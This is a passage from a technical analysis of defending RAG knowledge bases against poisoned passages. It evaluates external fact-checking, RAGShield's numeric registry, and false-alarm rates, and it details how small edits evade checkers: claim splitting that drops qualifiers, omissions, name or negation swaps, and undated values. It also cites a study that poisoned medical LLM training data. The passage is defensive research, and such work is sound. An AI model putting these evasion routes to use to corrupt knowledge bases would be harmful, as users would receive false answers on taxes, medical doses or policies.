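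Weighting can make an in-place edit more dangerous. Suppose the shop gives the handbook a weight of 3, and the FAQ page and the memo a weight of 1 each. If an attacker changes the FAQ page to 14 days, the true answer still wins by 4 to 1. But if an insider changes the handbook, the false answer wins by 3 to 2. With equal weights, it would have lost by 2 to 1.

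## How fact-checking against external sources works

External fact-checking looks outside the knowledge base for a second statement of a fact. This helps when only one retrieved passage states the fact, because comparing the retrieved passages with each other then fails. For example, if an attacker changes the only stored passage on the standard deduction, the checker can still find the right amount on the IRS website.

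Researchers developed fact-checking against external sources for purposes other than defending knowledge bases. FEVER, a 2018 benchmark, tests how well systems check claims written for the benchmark against Wikipedia. SAFE, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, splits a model's long answer into separate facts and checks each one with Google searches. AVeriTeC, now a common test for real-world claims, uses claims from articles by professional fact-checkers. None of the three tests the defence of a knowledge base, but the same steps work on a stored passage.

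### One passage, step by step

Suppose that in October 2024 an attacker changes the amount in the tax passage, and a fact-checker receives this version:

> For tax year 2025, the standard deduction for single filers is $15,500. The IRS adjusts the amount for inflation each year. Filers who itemise their deductions cannot take the standard deduction.

The checker first splits the passage into claims, usually with a language model. In this passage, each sentence contains one claim. *AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) also turns each claim into a subject, a predicate and an object, so that a program can compare it with other claims more easily.

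Each claim must then make sense on its own, so "The IRS adjusts the amount" becomes "The IRS adjusts the standard deduction". *DecMetrics* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Software can link expressions that refer to the same thing, or a language model can add the missing context. Claimify, a method from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), also detects sentences with several plausible readings that the context doesn't resolve. In that paper's tests, the source text entailed 99% of the claims Claimify extracted. Coverage matters just as much for a knowledge base, because nobody will check a claim that the extractor leaves out.

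Next, the checker chooses which claims to test. It can skip text that nobody could verify, such as examples and hypothetical cases. Fact-checkers in journalism also skip claims of little public interest. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) defines a check-worthy claim as one that attracts public interest and can influence how people behave. An operator needs a different criterion, such as how much harm a wrong answer could do. The first and third sentences of the tax passage affect how much tax people pay, so the checker should test them before the second.

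The checker turns the claim into search queries, and the wording of these queries greatly affects how much evidence it finds. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, compared several approaches on 20 claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 of them, searching with questions from a language model for 9, and searching with questions written by people for 16. Combining many kinds of query raised the total to 19.

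Many systems search by keywords and by embeddings, then merge the two ranked lists. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, use this formula:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + r_L(d))

The sum runs over the lists L that contain document d, and r_L(d) is the document's rank in that list, counting from 0. A document at the top of both lists scores 2/60, twice as much as one that tops a single list and is missing from the other. Another model then reorders the results by how well they fit the claim, and the system forwards at most eight passages.

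A language model reads these passages with the claim and gives a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough evidence. AVeriTeC adds a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence. Some systems use small models trained on examples of supported and unsupported claims, according to *GauntletScore* (2026), while others use general models that answer any yes-or-no question with a probability. Pavlíček's system accepts a "refuted" verdict only if the model's reply also marks at least one passage as refuting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise, it changes the verdict to "not enough information".

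For the altered tax passage, a checker that works properly would reach these verdicts:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| For tax year 2025, the standard deduction for single filers is $15,500. | The IRS announcement gives $15,000. | Refuted |
| The IRS adjusts the standard deduction for inflation each year. | IRS announcements of the yearly adjustments | Supported |
| Filers who itemise their deductions cannot take the standard deduction. | IRS guidance on choosing between the two | Supported |

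The operator must then decide what to do with the passage. Keeping it would leave a false amount in the knowledge base, and dropping it would lose two true claims. Flagging it for a person is safer, provided that the reviewer sees the IRS's own sentence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw none, and retrieved passages were a safer aid.

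The system could also correct the amount itself. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), all of the company Pegasi AI, inserted errors into answers about company finances and had models find and replace them. Their best model, a version of Phi-4 trained for the task, detected wrong numbers with an F1 score of 86%, wrong dates with 93% and wrong names with 92%. OpenAI's o3 scored 52% on numbers. But they gave the models the document that contained the right values, which an operator correcting a knowledge base would have to find first.

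The meaning of a "not enough evidence" result depends on the subject. It is a warning sign for a federal tax amount, which should be easy to find. The shop's 30-day limit is expected to get this result, so it is no reason to drop the passage.

### Results on real-world claims

The 2025 AVeriTeC competition used 1,000 claims from 2024. For each claim, the organisers supplied web pages from about 1,000 addresses, just under 600 of which yielded usable text. Systems had to run on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. A verdict counted only if the system's evidence covered more than half of the facts in the reference evidence. The winning system scored 33.17%, even though the organisers had added the reference evidence to each claim's collection of pages.

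All seven teams did badly on numerical claims, averaging 16%, compared with 30% for claims about events and properties. This is surprising because Akhtar and colleagues describe numerical claims as more straightforward to verify. The result is discouraging for anyone trying to catch changed amounts, but some of these claims require the checker to compare several statistics, whereas a checker can confirm the standard deduction on a single official page.

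Chen and colleagues report much higher figures for SkillCheck, which gives a language model written procedures based on the guidelines of the news agency AFP. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reached the right verdict on 76.9% of 491 AVeriTeC claims. This figure is not comparable with the competition's 33%, because the claims were older and a correct verdict counted regardless of the evidence. A program that always answered "refuted" would be right on about 61% of these claims. SkillCheck's best macro-F1, which gives each of the four verdicts equal weight, was only 50.2%, in a run with GPT-4o.

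Finding the evidence accounts for much of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues report that earlier systems exceeded 81.6% accuracy when given reference evidence, but reached between 54.2% and 72.8% with automatic search. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a small model with 9 billion parameters on the same 100 AVeriTeC claims under both conditions. It was right on 65% of them when it searched only the annotators' answers, and on 36% when it searched full collections of web pages. A program that chose its own searches ran the model about ten times as often and got 42%, an improvement too small to be conclusive with 100 claims.

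None of these tests used the strongest models of 2026, which may well do better. The choice of test claims is a more lasting problem. Roughly two-thirds of AVeriTeC claims are false, and Akhtar and colleagues note that leaning towards "refuted" improves a system's score. Nearly every claim in a knowledge base is true, so the same tendency would produce many false alarms there.

### The web, a reference work or a database

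Open-web search covers the most subjects and includes recent changes, such as the July 2025 increase in the standard deduction. But anyone can publish a page, including the attacker, so the checker has to judge which pages to trust. Chen and colleagues tested SkillCheck with Google on 199 claims and again found that it did better than the same system without the procedures. They allowed only pages published before each claim, so that the system could not find a later fact-check. An operator has no reason to exclude later pages, and could do somewhat better than the system did in these tests.

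A curated reference, such as an encyclopaedia or a set of official publications, is more consistent but covers less. FEVER uses Wikipedia and the SciFact benchmark uses selected scientific abstracts, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026). Curated references are also easier to search. Pavlíček's system retrieved complete evidence for 54 of 66 FEVER claims from a copy of Wikipedia with 5.4 million pages. With the AVeriTeC web collections, it retrieved every annotator-cited page for only 6 of 99 claims, partly because the collections held every cited page for just 39 of them.

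A structured database stores facts in fixed fields or relations, so a program can look up a value without interpreting prose. Lookups can be fast and exact, but the database contains only the relations that someone has entered.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues screened the output of medical language models against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are networks of relations between items such as drugs and diseases. If a model writes that a drug treats a disease, a program can check whether the graph contains that link. A graph with only such links would not help detect a changed dose.

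Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a dataset that developers use to train language models, so the falsehoods reached the answers through the model and not through retrieved documents. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* points out that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks, which is a reason to check what a model writes as well as how it scores. Screening of this kind works on finished text, so an operator could also apply it to passages or answers in a RAG system, though the study is not evidence of how well that would work.

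| Source | Main strength | Main weakness | Could it settle the standard deduction? | Could it settle the shop's return period? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Broad and recent | Quality varies, and outsiders can add pages | Yes, if the checker prefers official pages | Only if the shop publishes its rules |
| Curated reference | Consistent quality | Covers fewer subjects and may be out of date | Yes, with current IRS publications | Only with an approved copy of the rules |
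| Structured database | Fast, exact lookup | Contains only what someone has entered | Yes, if it stores the year and filing status | Only if the shop has entered the rule |

For private facts, the operator has to supply the outside source. The shop could keep its approved policies in a separate system that the handbook's editors cannot change.

### RAGShield's registry of numbers

RAGShield checks only numbers, using a database that it builds from the knowledge base itself. It first searches each document for amounts in common government formats, such as "$15,000" or "6.2%". It then applies 120 hand-written patterns to find the subject of each amount, and 16 more for qualifiers such as "single filer". A sentence that names no subject takes the one from an earlier sentence, or from a later one if nothing earlier fits. The altered tax passage would produce this record:

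(standard deduction, single filer, 15,500, US dollars)

The program looks in its registry for claims from other sources with the same subject, qualifier and unit. If it finds none, it ignores the qualifier, and if that fails too, it looks for claims with a similar value. It then calculates the share of these sources that agree with the new claim:

κ = (other sources whose value is within ε of the new one) / (all other sources found)

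A claim is verified if κ is above 0.8, suspicious if κ is 0, and disputed in between. These rules require at least two other sources. If there is only one, the claim is suspicious when that source disagrees and unverified when it agrees. In Patil's example, three sources give $15,000 and none gives $15,500, so κ is 0 and the system blocks the new passage. When a user asks a question, the system replaces a blocked passage with the most trusted passage that contains the agreed value.

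The registry is external to the document but not to the knowledge base, so RAGShield is closer to the comparison of passages in the previous section than to a check against the IRS website. It improves on voting among retrieved passages by comparing exact values and searching the entire collection instead of the top five results. But like voting, it is weak when only one passage states a fact, and someone who can edit one stored passage may be able to edit the others. Patil suggests filling the registry from official publications, which would make the check external.

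### What the 430 detections show

The main test used 2,742 passages from five IRS publications. RAGShield extracted 2,205 numerical claims and grouped them under 199 combinations of subject, qualifier and unit. Patil selected the 86 combinations that appeared in at least two passages. For each, he made four false values by adding $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, and a fifth by lowering the true value about 3% to imitate the previous year's amount. RAGShield detected all 430 false values.

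This selection left out the other 113 combinations, more than half of the total. If an attacker changed one of those, there would be no second source to check it against, so the result applies only to facts that appear more than once in the collection.

The 430 attacks are also not independent trials, because the program flags any difference larger than ε. If it catches an added $100, it will almost certainly catch an added $500 in the same place. Patil gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 1% for the attack success rate, but with 86 independent trials, the same method gives an upper limit of about 4%.

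The test for false alarms is a bigger problem. Patil ran RAGShield on 100 Wikipedia passages and reported no false positives, but the passages contained no government figures for the program to check. The paper gives no false-positive rate for unedited IRS passages. A program that flagged every amount in the IRS publications would have achieved the same two results.

The comparison is likely to raise false alarms. As Patil describes it, it does not use the tax year, so a correct sentence about the 2024 deduction of $14,600 could conflict with one about 2025. When the program ignores the qualifier, it could compare the deduction for single people with the one for married couples. It would also have flagged the correct amount of $15,750 in July 2025, because every older source gave $15,000. The system has a separate calendar that schedules new IRS amounts for October or November, so the July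 change would have raised a second alarm. Unless a person stepped in, the system would have kept supplying the outdated amount.

The quality of the extraction is uncertain too. On 12 passages with 25 known claims, the program found all 25 but also extracted 5 other amounts, so its precision was 83.3%. In the IRS publications, it assigned a subject to 99.8% of the amounts, but this figure does not measure whether the subjects were correct. The figure also rose from 40.5% as Patil added patterns and rules for the same publications, so it may be lower on new documents. Other fields, such as drug doses or bank fees, would need new patterns.

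Patil also offers a lower bound on the chance of detecting a false value:

P_detect ≥ p_rec · (1 − (1 − p_prec)^k)

Here p_rec is the extractor's recall, p_prec is its precision, and k is the number of sources in the registry. With a recall of 1, a precision of 0.833 and three sources, the bound is 0.995.

Patil's own results contradict this bound. In a separate experiment with three clean sources, RAGShield detected 83.3% of the false values, when it should have caught at least 99.5%. The percentages in that experiment fit a total of 24 cases. If there were 24, RAGShield missed four, and a detector with a true detection rate of 99.5% would miss four or more in only about one in 200,000 such experiments.

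The formula treats extraction errors in the three sources as independent. But the same patterns extract claims from all three, so a phrase that causes an error in one source will probably cause errors in the others. If the sources always failed together, they would be equivalent to one source. Setting k to 1 gives 83.3%, which is exactly the rate in the experiment, though this may be a coincidence. The precision figure also doesn't suit the formula well, because at least some of the extraction errors were additional amounts, such as a total that appeared next to its two parts, rather than misreadings of the claim being checked.

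The bound also depends on the sources being independent. Patil counts two sources as independent if a value reaches them through different publication channels, such as an IRS notice and the Federal Register. In the main test, however, two sections of the same IRS publication could count as two sources. Comparing those sections can guard against an edit to one passage, but not against an editor who changes the whole publication.

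The end-to-end test used only eight questions. A model with 1.1 billion parameters gave the false amount every time without RAGShield, and the correct amount seven times with it. Patil, the paper's only author, wrote the patterns, the attacks and the simplified versions of the rival defences, so an independent test would add a lot. Comparing exact values is still sound, because a registry can detect a $500 change that leaves an embedding almost the same. But the 430 detections do not show how well this would work in an ordinary knowledge base.

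### Ten poisoned passages in a million

Even an accurate fact-checker produces many false alarms when poisoning is rare. Suppose that a knowledge base holds a million passages, of which 10 are poisoned. A checker catches 95% of poisoned passages and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Its precision is

(0.95 × 10) / (0.95 × 10 + 0.02 × 999,990) = 9.5 / 20,009.3 ≈ 0.0005

The checker flags about 20,000 passages, and roughly one in 2,100 of them is poisoned. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need 667 hours, or nearly 17 weeks at 40 hours a week. For half of the flagged passages to be poisoned, the checker could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 clean passages.

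A false positive rate of 2% may be optimistic. In the AVeriTeC competition, human reviewers checked a sample of the systems' evidence and verdicts. Of the claims the reviewers considered supported, the systems had labelled 12% as refuted. The sample was small and the claims were controversial, so the rate for ordinary passages could be much lower. At 12%, a million passages would produce about 120,000 false alarms.

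The rate for a passage also depends on how many claims it contains. If the checker wrongly refutes 2% of true claims, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a passage with three claims is

1 − 0.98³ = 0.059

or about 6%. The number of wrongly flagged passages then rises from 20,000 to nearly 59,000.

Running a second checker on the flagged passages would reduce their number. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent errors, about 400 clean passages and 9 poisoned ones would still be flagged, which a reviewer could manage. But two checkers that search the same websites with similar models will often make the same mistakes, so more passages than that would remain.

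### On entry or after retrieval

Checking every claim on entry takes a lot of computation. At three claims per passage, a million passages contain three million claims. The fastest system in the AVeriTeC competition took 7 seconds per claim, and the winner took 54. On a single processor of the same kind, checking all the claims once would take 243 days with the fastest system and just over five years with the winner. More processors would shorten this time, but the total amount of computation would stay the same.

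If the system checks only the five passages retrieved for a question, it has about 15 claims to test. Testing them one after another would take between 105 seconds and 13 minutes, too long for a customer asking about a kettle. The system could test them at the same time, or test only the claim that its draft answer depends on, but even a single claim takes 7 to 54 seconds. Checks may take longer in live use, because the competition let teams run each step on all 1,000 claims before starting the next.

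Checking after retrieval produces fewer false alarms for each poisoned passage it finds, because attackers design their passages to be retrieved. Suppose each question retrieves five passages, and one question in 1,000 retrieves a poisoned one. Over 1,000 questions, the checker sees one poisoned passage, which it has about a 95% chance of flagging, and 4,999 clean ones, of which it wrongly flags 2%, or about 100. Roughly one alarm in 106 is then real, compared with one in 2,100 when passages are checked on entry. But these false alarms affect users directly. The system would wrongly flag at least one passage for nearly 10% of ordinary questions, and sometimes that passage would be the only one with the answer.

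Where a check should run depends partly on how long it takes. Patil estimates that RAGShield takes 7 milliseconds to check each document on entry, so it could process a million in about two hours. It adds about 8 milliseconds to each question. A lookup this fast can run at both points, while a full search for evidence is easier to justify for retrieved passages or for documents whose errors would do serious harm.

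An operator can also save each verdict and reuse it until the passage changes. Without saved verdicts, a system that checks five passages per question will have done as much work after 200,000 questions as it would take to check the full collection. Saved verdicts need expiry dates because true claims can become outdated.

After the first pass, the entry check only has to cover new and changed passages. If 1,000 passages change each day, the fastest competition system could check their 3,000 claims in about six hours. At a 2% false positive rate per passage, a reviewer would have about 20 false alarms a day. This works only if the operator's software detects every change.

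## Where fact-checking misses a small edit

Suppose the operator's software detects every change and sends each changed passage to an external fact-checker. There is a good argument that the checker will catch a small edit. It tests what a passage claims, so being fluent or resembling the original doesn't help the edited text pass.

The argument has four premises:

1. The edit made a statement false.
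2. The altered detail ends up in a claim that the checker tests.
3. Evidence that settles the claim exists outside the knowledge base, and the search finds it.
4. The model that gives the verdict notices the difference between the claim and the evidence.

### Multiplying the four steps

The chance of catching an edit is the product of four probabilities:

P(caught) = p_false · p_claim · p_evidence · p_verdict

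Each factor is the probability that a premise holds when the earlier ones do. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that 60% of an attacker's small edits make a statement false. In 95% of those cases, the altered detail reaches a claim. The search then finds the right evidence 90% of the time, and the model then gives the verdict "refuted" 90% of the time:

0.60 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.46

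The checker catches fewer than half of all the edits and 77% of those that change a fact. With a perfect verdict model, it would catch only 86% of the fact-changing edits.

Attackers who know the defence can succeed more often than average by choosing an edit for which one factor is close to zero. If the shop's return period appears only in the handbook, p_evidence is zero, and improving the other steps will not help detect a change to it.

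Published experiments usually measure one step at a time. Multiplying the average success rates gives only a rough estimate of the overall rate, because a hard claim tends to fail at several steps. Suppose half of the false claims pass the last three steps every time, and the other half pass each step 80% of the time. Each step has an average success rate of 90%, so multiplying them gives 73%, but the actual rate is (1 + 0.8³) / 2, or 76%.

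### Edits that leave nothing false

When an edit preserves meaning, p_false is zero and the checker has nothing to refute. Most such edits are harmless, but Wen and colleagues made a GraphRAG system much less accurate with edits meant to preserve each passage's local meaning.

Selective omission has the same effect, since deleting the rule about itemised expenses leaves only true sentences in the tax passage. The operator could reverse the check and test whether the passage contains the claims on the IRS website, which would reveal the missing rule. But the website also has rules for dependants, people over 65 and many other groups, and an unaltered three-sentence passage leaves out nearly all of them. The reversed check would flag almost every short passage unless someone had listed the conditions each one must contain.

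Checking the draft answer is more promising. If the shortened passage leads the assistant to tell a filer that she can take both deductions, the answer contains a false claim that can be refuted with IRS guidance. However, this check catches the error only when someone asks a question that elicits the false claim, and it leaves the shortened passage in the knowledge base.

RefineRAG's word swaps are a different case because its passages still contain a false claim. Wang and colleagues checked by hand that each target answer contradicts the true one, and the swaps don't change the key words of the question or the false answer. The questions are also about public facts, for which outside evidence should often exist, so a fact-checker might catch many of these passages.

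### How splitting a passage loses the altered detail

Suppose an attacker changes the year instead of the amount:

> For tax year 2024, the standard deduction for single filers is $15,000.

This is false, because the amount for 2024 was $14,600. An extractor that aims for very short claims might split the sentence like this:

- The standard deduction for single filers is $15,000.
- The amount is for tax year 2024.

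The IRS announcement of October 2024 supports the first claim. The second hardly makes sense alone, and a checker might skip it, or accept it because there was a deduction for 2024. The error is in pairing the year with the amount, and neither claim contains both.

The extractor can drop other qualifiers in the same way. If the attacker replaces "single filers" with "married couples filing jointly" and the extractor drops the filing status, the checker tests only whether the deduction is $15,000. In the shop's handbook, the attacker might change "unopened goods" to "opened goods". If the extractor then shortens the sentence to "Customers may return goods within 30 days", it removes the altered word, and an approved copy of the policy would probably seem to support the shortened claim.

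Splitting a sentence into claims can also add details. *DecMetrics* gives the example "She held a role under John Major", which a model split into "She held a role in government" and "The role was under John Major". The original sentence does not mention government. If the role was in a party office, the checker would refute a claim that is not in the passage.

Rewriting each claim so that it can be understood on its own carries a similar risk. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* criticises an earlier method, Molecular Facts, for forcing the model to resolve every ambiguity and for relying on what the model remembers instead of on the sentence and its context. If a passage is poisoned, a model that fills gaps from memory may restore the true detail. The checker would then confirm the corrected claim, and the false one would stay in the knowledge base.

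*TriQua* (2026) reduces the problem by recording a basic fact as a subject, a relation and an object, adding any qualifiers, and treating the whole as one claim. In the tax example, the year and the filing status would stay with the amount, so the false combination would reach the checker. The method still depends on the extractor identifying "for tax year 2024" as a qualifier.

*TriQua* also tests whether each extracted claim keeps the meaning of the source without adding anything unsupported. Such a test examines only extracted claims, so it cannot detect a sentence that the extractor skipped. To catch such omissions, an operator could add a simple program that lists every number, date, name and negation in the passage and confirms that each appears in at least one claim.

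### Searching with an altered claim

Changing a number has little effect on an embedding, which helps the fact-checker because a search for the $15,500 claim should return nearly the same pages as a search for the $15,000 one. Changing a name can lead the search to different pages. If the edited passage says the Social Security Administration adjusts the standard deduction, the search may return pages about the agency's yearly adjustment of benefits.

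Magomere and colleagues measured how much edits to a claim harm the search for evidence. They used GPT-4o to edit fact-checked tweets in six ways: changed capitalisation, typos, negation, replaced names, general rewriting, and translation into four English dialects or English-based creoles. Most of the edits came in a mild and a strong version. They then used GPT-4o again to discard edits to which the original fact-check no longer applied.

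The team then searched for the matching fact-check with 12 retrieval methods. They scored the results by mean average precision, which is higher when the right fact-check ranks nearer the top of the first 20 results. When there is one right fact-check, first place scores 100, second 50 and fourth 25. The table shows how many points four of the methods gained or lost on a collection of short fact-checks. BM25 searches by keywords, and the other three use embeddings.

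| Edit to the claim | BM25 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | sentence-t5-large | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many typing errors | −15.0 | −8.4 | −5.4 | 0.0 |
| One negation | +0.5 | +0.2 | −27.2 | −0.5 |
| Double negation | −2.6 | −4.2 | −14.7 | −2.4 |
| All names replaced | −12.4 | −9.8 | −5.4 | −0.3 |

NV-Embed-v2, which is built on a large language model, was barely affected. Sentence-t5-large performed very badly with negation, probably because it was trained to separate contradictory sentences. That separation would help detect an edit, but here it ranks the refuting evidence lower.

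On a second collection, where the fact-checks were full articles, NV-Embed-v2 lost 13 points when all names changed and about 1 point when only one did. The smaller loss is more relevant because an attacker making a small edit will usually change one name.

The team also added a reranker, a second model that reorders the first results, which helped the weaker methods most. On the short fact-checks, one negation lowered sentence-t5-large's score by 27.2 points without the reranker and by 18.5 with it. But NV-Embed-v2's loss rose from 0.5 points to 7.6, so adding a reranker to a good retriever can make negated claims harder to check.

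Magomere and colleagues tried three remedies on all-mpnet-base-v2, a small and widely used model. They trained it on matching pairs of claims and fact-checks, trained it to give edited claims nearly the same embeddings as the originals, and had GPT-4o rewrite each claim in a standard form before the search. With all three, the score rose from 66 to 89 for claims with replaced names and from 65 to 87 for claims in Nigerian Pidgin. On new claims from another source, the best combination raised the score from 53 to 62. NV-Embed-v2 scored 64 on those claims without any of the remedies, though it needs more storage and runs more slowly.

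The study is limited as evidence about poisoned passages. None of its six types of edit targets numbers. The same fact-check also still applied after every edit, so the experiment measured only whether the search finds the evidence, not whether a checker detects that a fact has changed. The third remedy could even hide the change, since a model that rewrites a claim might correct it. An operator should therefore use the standard form only for searching and base the verdict on the passage's own wording.

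Fact-checking may fail when it finds only part of the evidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, a Llama model judged 80% of English claims correctly with the full reference evidence, but 56% after a targeted removal of 40% of that evidence.

### Claims that no source can settle

Even a perfect search finds no evidence for some claims, such as those about a shop's unpublished rules or a hospital's internal procedures. When a fact is new, few pages support it, and outdated pages may outnumber them. A checker could therefore have rejected the correct figure for the US standard deduction just after it rose in July 2025.

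Values that change every year cause the opposite problem, because plenty of genuine evidence supports an old value. Suppose an attacker changes the 2026 standard deduction for single filers from $16,100 to $15,750. The current IRS announcement refutes the edited sentence if it gives the year, but if it reads only "The standard deduction for single filers is $15,750", the search may find an official page about 2025 that supports it.

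A checker can avoid this by adding a reference year to undated claims before it searches. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) similarly creates its test documents by altering a document to give a wrong answer, and accepts the result only if the answer is wrong as of a stated year. For a knowledge base, the reference year should normally be the year users will read the passage, because people assume an undated amount is current.

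When the verdict is "not enough evidence", the operator can reject the passage or admit it. Let q be the probability that an unverifiable passage is false, H the harm from admitting a false one, and L the loss from rejecting a true one. Rejecting is the better choice if

q · H > (1 − q) · L

Suppose one in 1,000 unverifiable passages is false. Rejecting them all makes sense only if a false passage does more than 999 times as much harm as losing a true one. That is unlikely for the rules in the shop's handbook, but it could be true for a drug dose, where a wrong figure might kill a patient and a missing one means a nurse has to ask the pharmacist.

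Attackers can exploit either rule. If the operator admits passages that nobody can verify, attackers will choose private facts or make false claims too vague to check, which raises q. If the operator rejects them, an attacker can get true passages removed by making them too vague to verify. Changing "the standard deduction" to "that benefit" might produce a verdict of "not enough evidence", and the system would then delete a correct passage.

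*DecMetrics* suggests that a checker can disregard or label claims that nobody could prove true or false, such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". If the checker disregards them, they enter the knowledge base anyway. Labelling is also safer for factual claims that the checker cannot verify, because the answering model can then include a note that the return period comes from the handbook alone. The operator can reserve human review for unverifiable changes to passages where an error could do serious harm. This keeps the handbook available, but users still cannot tell from a label which of its statements are false.

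### Whether the model notices the change

Once the checker has the right evidence, the verdict depends on reading it closely. VitaminC, a dataset from 2021, tests this by pairing one claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an editor revised a fact. For the claim that a film grossed more than $25 million, one version might give $24.9 million and the other $25.3 million. A model that judged the claim by its wording alone would return the same verdict for both versions and get one wrong.

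*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the part of VitaminC in which the revision changed a number. The model gave the right verdict in 91% of individual cases and was right about both versions in 84% of the 5,227 pairs.

They also ran the opposite test, changing a number in the claim and keeping the evidence the same. The claims come from QuanTemp, a collection of real numerical claims from fact-checking organisations, and every model received the correct evidence. The table combines these results with those of a similar test in *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), which supplied the GPT-5 figures. The first row shows how often each model accepted unaltered true claims, and the other rows show how often it rejected them after a change made them false. The two studies used slightly different sets of claims.

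| Change to a true claim | Example | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3-8B trained on altered claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 78% | 93% |
| Random number | "12 points" became "47 points" | 89% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong approximate number | "50 years" became "about 5 years" | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Wrong range | "30 million" became "10–15 million" | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Wrong number in words | "3.5%" became "thirty-five percent" | 86% | 86% | 96% |
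| Reversed sign | "5%" became "-5%" | 33% | 39% | 98% |
| Hidden number | "3.5%" became "####" | 20% | 17% | 100% |

The low scores in the last two rows matter less than they seem to, because a string of hash signs is easy to spot without a fact-checker and the figures for reversed signs come from only about 50 claims. The four rows above them are closer to a fine-grained edit. There, GPT-5.4 Pro caught between 86% and 93% of the changes, no better than the older GPT-5. A p_verdict of about 0.9 is therefore plausible for a changed number when the evidence is right.

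But GPT-5.4 Pro also rejected 22% of the true claims. If its errors were independent, a passage with three true claims would have a 53% chance of at least one false alarm at that rate. The rate should be lower for ordinary passages, because the QuanTemp claims are ones that professional fact-checkers thought worth investigating, the researchers had removed the verdict summaries from the evidence, and the models had to answer true or false with no option for insufficient evidence.

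Warning a model about altered numbers also makes it reject more true claims. In the 2025 study, Aarnes and Setty added examples of altered claims to the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, then caught 88% of reversed signs, up from 59%, but accepted only 63% of the unaltered true claims, down from 72%. This would be a bad tradeoff for a knowledge base where nearly every claim is true.

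### What training can fix

Training on ordinary fact-checks can make a model much worse at noticing altered numbers. When Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B only on QuanTemp's original claims, it accepted 96% of the true ones but rejected only 6% to 13% of the altered ones, depending on the type of change. They conclude that the model had learned to confirm the wording of a claim without comparing it with the evidence. An operator who buys a specialised fact-checking model should therefore test it on altered claims first.

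Adding altered claims to the training produced the much better results in the table's last column. The gain was largest for small changes, at 7.5 percentage points when the new number was within 10% of the old one, compared with 2.9 points when it differed by more than 100%. Changing $15,000 to $15,500 is an edit of about 3%, the kind this training helps with most.

However, the training helps only with the kinds of comparison it includes. On the VitaminC pairs, the same trained model got both versions right in only 54% of cases, down from 84% before the training. It accepted $24.9 million as evidence for "more than $25 million", apparently because it had learned to check whether two numbers are roughly equal. Company rules often contain limits like this, such as "within 30 days" or "no more than 20 kg". After training on both datasets, the model got 97% of the VitaminC pairs and 98% of the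 QuanTemp claims right.

An attacker can also look for a type of change that the model wasn't trained on. When Aarnes and Setty excluded numbers written as words from the training data, the model caught 62% of them instead of 96%.

### Negation, hedging and mixed errors

Evidence on negation is less direct. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) measured how often models change their answers when a question contains a negation. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer 48% of the time on average, and the highest figure among the seven models was 63%. An unchanged answer may be right if the original answer was wrong, and GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 52% of the original questions correctly. The models were also answering questions, some of them about images, rather than checking facts, so the test does not give a value for p_verdict. But the results are a reason to test a fact-checker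 on swaps such as "cannot" and "can" before relying on it.

Hedged wording can also affect the verdict. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) found that rewriting claims in a more hedged style significantly shifted a verifier's confidence, though it studied claims that involve images. One kind of rewriting shifted confidence by 0.03 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to change the verdict only when confidence is already near the system's threshold.

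Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on a wider mixture of errors. They wrote a long report on 25 subjects, citing a web page for each claim, then used 19 strategies to introduce factual errors and unsuitable sources. In one case, the report calls a Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. The models had to decide whether each of 624 citations supported its claim, and only 18% of the citations did.

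The F1 scores for recognising supported claims ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.75 would mean the model rejected a quarter of the supported claims and accepted about 6% of the unsupported ones. The differences between the models could be due to chance, so the results don't justify paying for the most expensive one.

Combining several models may not settle the difficult cases either. Leung and colleagues used six models to prepare the correct labels, but the models disagreed about factual support for 115 of the 624 citations. A person then decided the disputed cases, and the individual models had matched that person's decisions in 43% to 67% of them.

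## When the external evidence is poisoned too

The tests of verdict models described so far mostly supplied correct evidence. In live use, a fact-checker gets its evidence from another collection of documents, such as the web or an encyclopaedia, which someone may also have altered. An operator who relies on external fact-checking therefore has to trust that collection.

### When two collections are independent

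The check fails if both collections contain the same false statement. Let K be the event that the knowledge base contains a particular falsehood, and E the event that the evidence contains it too. The probability of both is

P(K and E) = P(K) · P(E | K)

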